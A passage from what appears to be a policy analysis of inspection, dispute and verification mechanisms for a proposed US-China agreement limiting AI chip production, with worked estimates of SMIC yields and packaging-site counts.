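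Controls can also lead Chinese firms to stockpile machines before the rules take effect. The American Enterprise Institute says that a two-year delay in widening Dutch controls, until September 2024, let Chinese firms buy many machines. The MATCH Act's 150-day period could set off another rush. The harm to verification would be limited, because ASML would have a record of every machine.

The disagreement depends partly on whether China would build its own suppliers anyway, which it probably would. Beijing made self-reliance in chips a national goal before Washington restricted Huawei in 2019, so relief might slow the shift to domestic machines but would not end it. A halt regime could therefore limit sales of new scanners, as long as servicing of the old ones continued. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, warns that Washington could again press ASML to cut sales to China.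 That pressure would fit this policy if it applied only to sales and not to servicing.

### Who decides on an inspection

Even with good terms, some inspections would be contentious. Under the MIRI draft, the Council can make new decisions only by consensus, so the United States and China each have a veto. Each can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change some limits alone, including the training thresholds, but those changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

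Any party can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. But both Council members must agree, so China could block a visit to a suspected fab in Shenzhen, and the United States could block one in Arizona.

Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A council of two cannot use that rule because both members would be barred from voting.

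A quota of inspections that don't need a council's approval would work better. In the first three years of the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each make 20 short-notice inspections a year at the other's declared sites without such approval. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Negotiators could make some of those 20 a right, perhaps limited at first to declared fabs and the buildings around them.

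China's veto matters less at a known plant. Under the halting clause in Article VI, production there stays stopped until the Technical Body declares the monitoring acceptable. The United States could veto that declaration, and China could not lawfully restart the Ascend lines by blocking a decision. China would therefore lose its right to produce at SMIC if it refused inspectors there, but it would face no automatic penalty for refusing them at a suspected secret plant.

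A refusal is weak evidence of a hidden plant if an innocent government would often refuse too. Suppose the other parties put the chance of a hidden plant at 10% and think a guilty government would refuse inspection 90% of the time. If an innocent government would refuse half the time, perhaps to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden plant only to about 17%. If an innocent government would refuse just 10% of the time, a refusal raises it to 50%. Protecting secrets well during inspections therefore makes a refusal more informative, because innocent governments have fewer reasons to refuse.

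### What national verification adds

Under Article X, the United States and China also each run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies and everything the Technical Body collects. If China blocked an inspection, American analysts could still reach a conclusion. Harack and colleagues think that these unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of another state's activities, such as its investment in computing and power. That might be enough to identify a large fab, but not to settle a dispute over yield.

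Parallel verification has two drawbacks. It is why data is transferred unfiltered, which heightens China's fear of sanctions. The two governments could also reach opposite conclusions, and the draft provides no neutral judge to settle the dispute. A finding of violation requires the Council's approval, so China could veto a finding against itself.

The remaining option is Article XII, which lets a single party take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, as a last resort. The party needs credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence, which a blocked inspection may prevent it from getting. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state over missing wafers also would not be believable. The agreement therefore needs responses that are stronger than a complaint but stop short of an attack.

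### A graded response to incomplete access

The draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The later deadlines below are illustrative. The last column shows what Huawei's suppliers would finish by each date at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026. This is the most that could go uncounted if China closed every plant to inspectors.

| Days after refusal | Response | Needs China's cooperation | Output by then (H100-equivalents) |
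|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Assume output at the top of the estimated range | No | 12,000 |
| 14 | Carry out compensating checks | Yes | 34,000 |
| 30 | Suspend reciprocal steps | No | 72,000 |
| 60 | Stop production at the unverified plant | Yes | 145,000 |

The other parties could discourage secrecy by assuming high output. If China declared 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 and the highest credible estimate was 880,000, they would treat the 350,000 difference as real production and deduct it from China's future production allowance. This would not locate any undeclared chips, however, and the 880,000 figure is only an estimate. The difference is also more than 100 times the suggested significant quantity of 3,200, so the other parties could accept this arrangement only for a short time.

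If China refuses access, compensating checks should provide the specific information it withheld. If SMIC closed its test floor, inspectors would need another way to measure yield, which extra satellite images would not give them. If it closed the whole building, they could watch the gate and audit SMIC's purchases of blank wafers.

When the other parties suspend reciprocal steps, they should begin with benefits such as chip sales. They should suspend service licences later, because ASML's engineers help show where the scanners are. They should suspend Chinese inspectors' visits to American plants last, because if each side expelled the other's inspectors, both would lose records they could never fully replace.

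The final step is to stop AI chip production at the plant, as Article VI requires. If China ignored the order, foreign suppliers could withhold photoresist and maintenance, but a well-stocked plant might run for months. China could also leave the agreement. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. China would be unlikely to hand over SMIC's scanners. A year's uncounted output would come to 275 significant quantities.

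### If China opens packaging sites but not fabs

Partial access is more likely than complete refusal. China might, for example, open every declared packaging site but keep inspectors out of SMIC and CXMT. Both sides might even choose this as a first stage, because packaging firms have fewer secrets and Washington could offer a modest reward, such as a promise not to restrict firms that admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues sketch a slower staged plan, which begins with declarations and voluntary disclosures and reaches negotiations on chip production monitoring only in the third of six stages. Beijing would fear that each concession would lead to another demand, and Washington would fear that China would take the first reward and grant no further access.

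Over a year, inspectors at the packaging sites might count 1.07 million working Ascend 950s. If each package holds two dies and one package in five failed, the sites must have received about 2.7 million good dies. SMIC might declare 53,400 Ascend wafers at a yield of 35%, which also gives about 2.7 million, so the figures would agree.

They would also agree if SMIC's true yield were 45% and it had kept the extra dies. The count at the packaging sites would be the same, but SMIC would have about 760,000 hidden dies, enough for 305,000 chips after packaging failures. Those chips would amount to 154,000 H100-equivalents, or 48 significant quantities.

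| Statement | Could inspectors certify it? |
|---|---|
| The declared sites finished 1.07 million working Ascend 950s | Yes |
| Every one of those chips has a recorded serial number and first recipient | Yes |
| The declared sites used no more memory than they reported | Yes |
| SMIC made only 2.7 million good dies | No, only that at least that many reached the sites |
| China has no hidden store of dies | No |
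| China has no secret packaging line | No |

China could close much of this gap without letting anyone into the fab. SMIC could send whole, untested wafers to the packaging sites in sealed carriers, and technicians there could test and saw them in front of inspectors. The inspectors would see every die on each wafer, so SMIC could no longer hide good dies by reporting a falsely low yield. To divert a significant quantity, SMIC would have to hold back about 330 wafers, and inspectors at the fab's gate could look for the carriers.

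This arrangement would reveal SMIC's yield but not its recipes or the condition of its machines. It would suit Beijing if the recipes and the machines' condition were the secrets it most wanted to protect. If Beijing refused this too, the inspectors could certify only that China made at least 1.07 million Ascend 950s that year.
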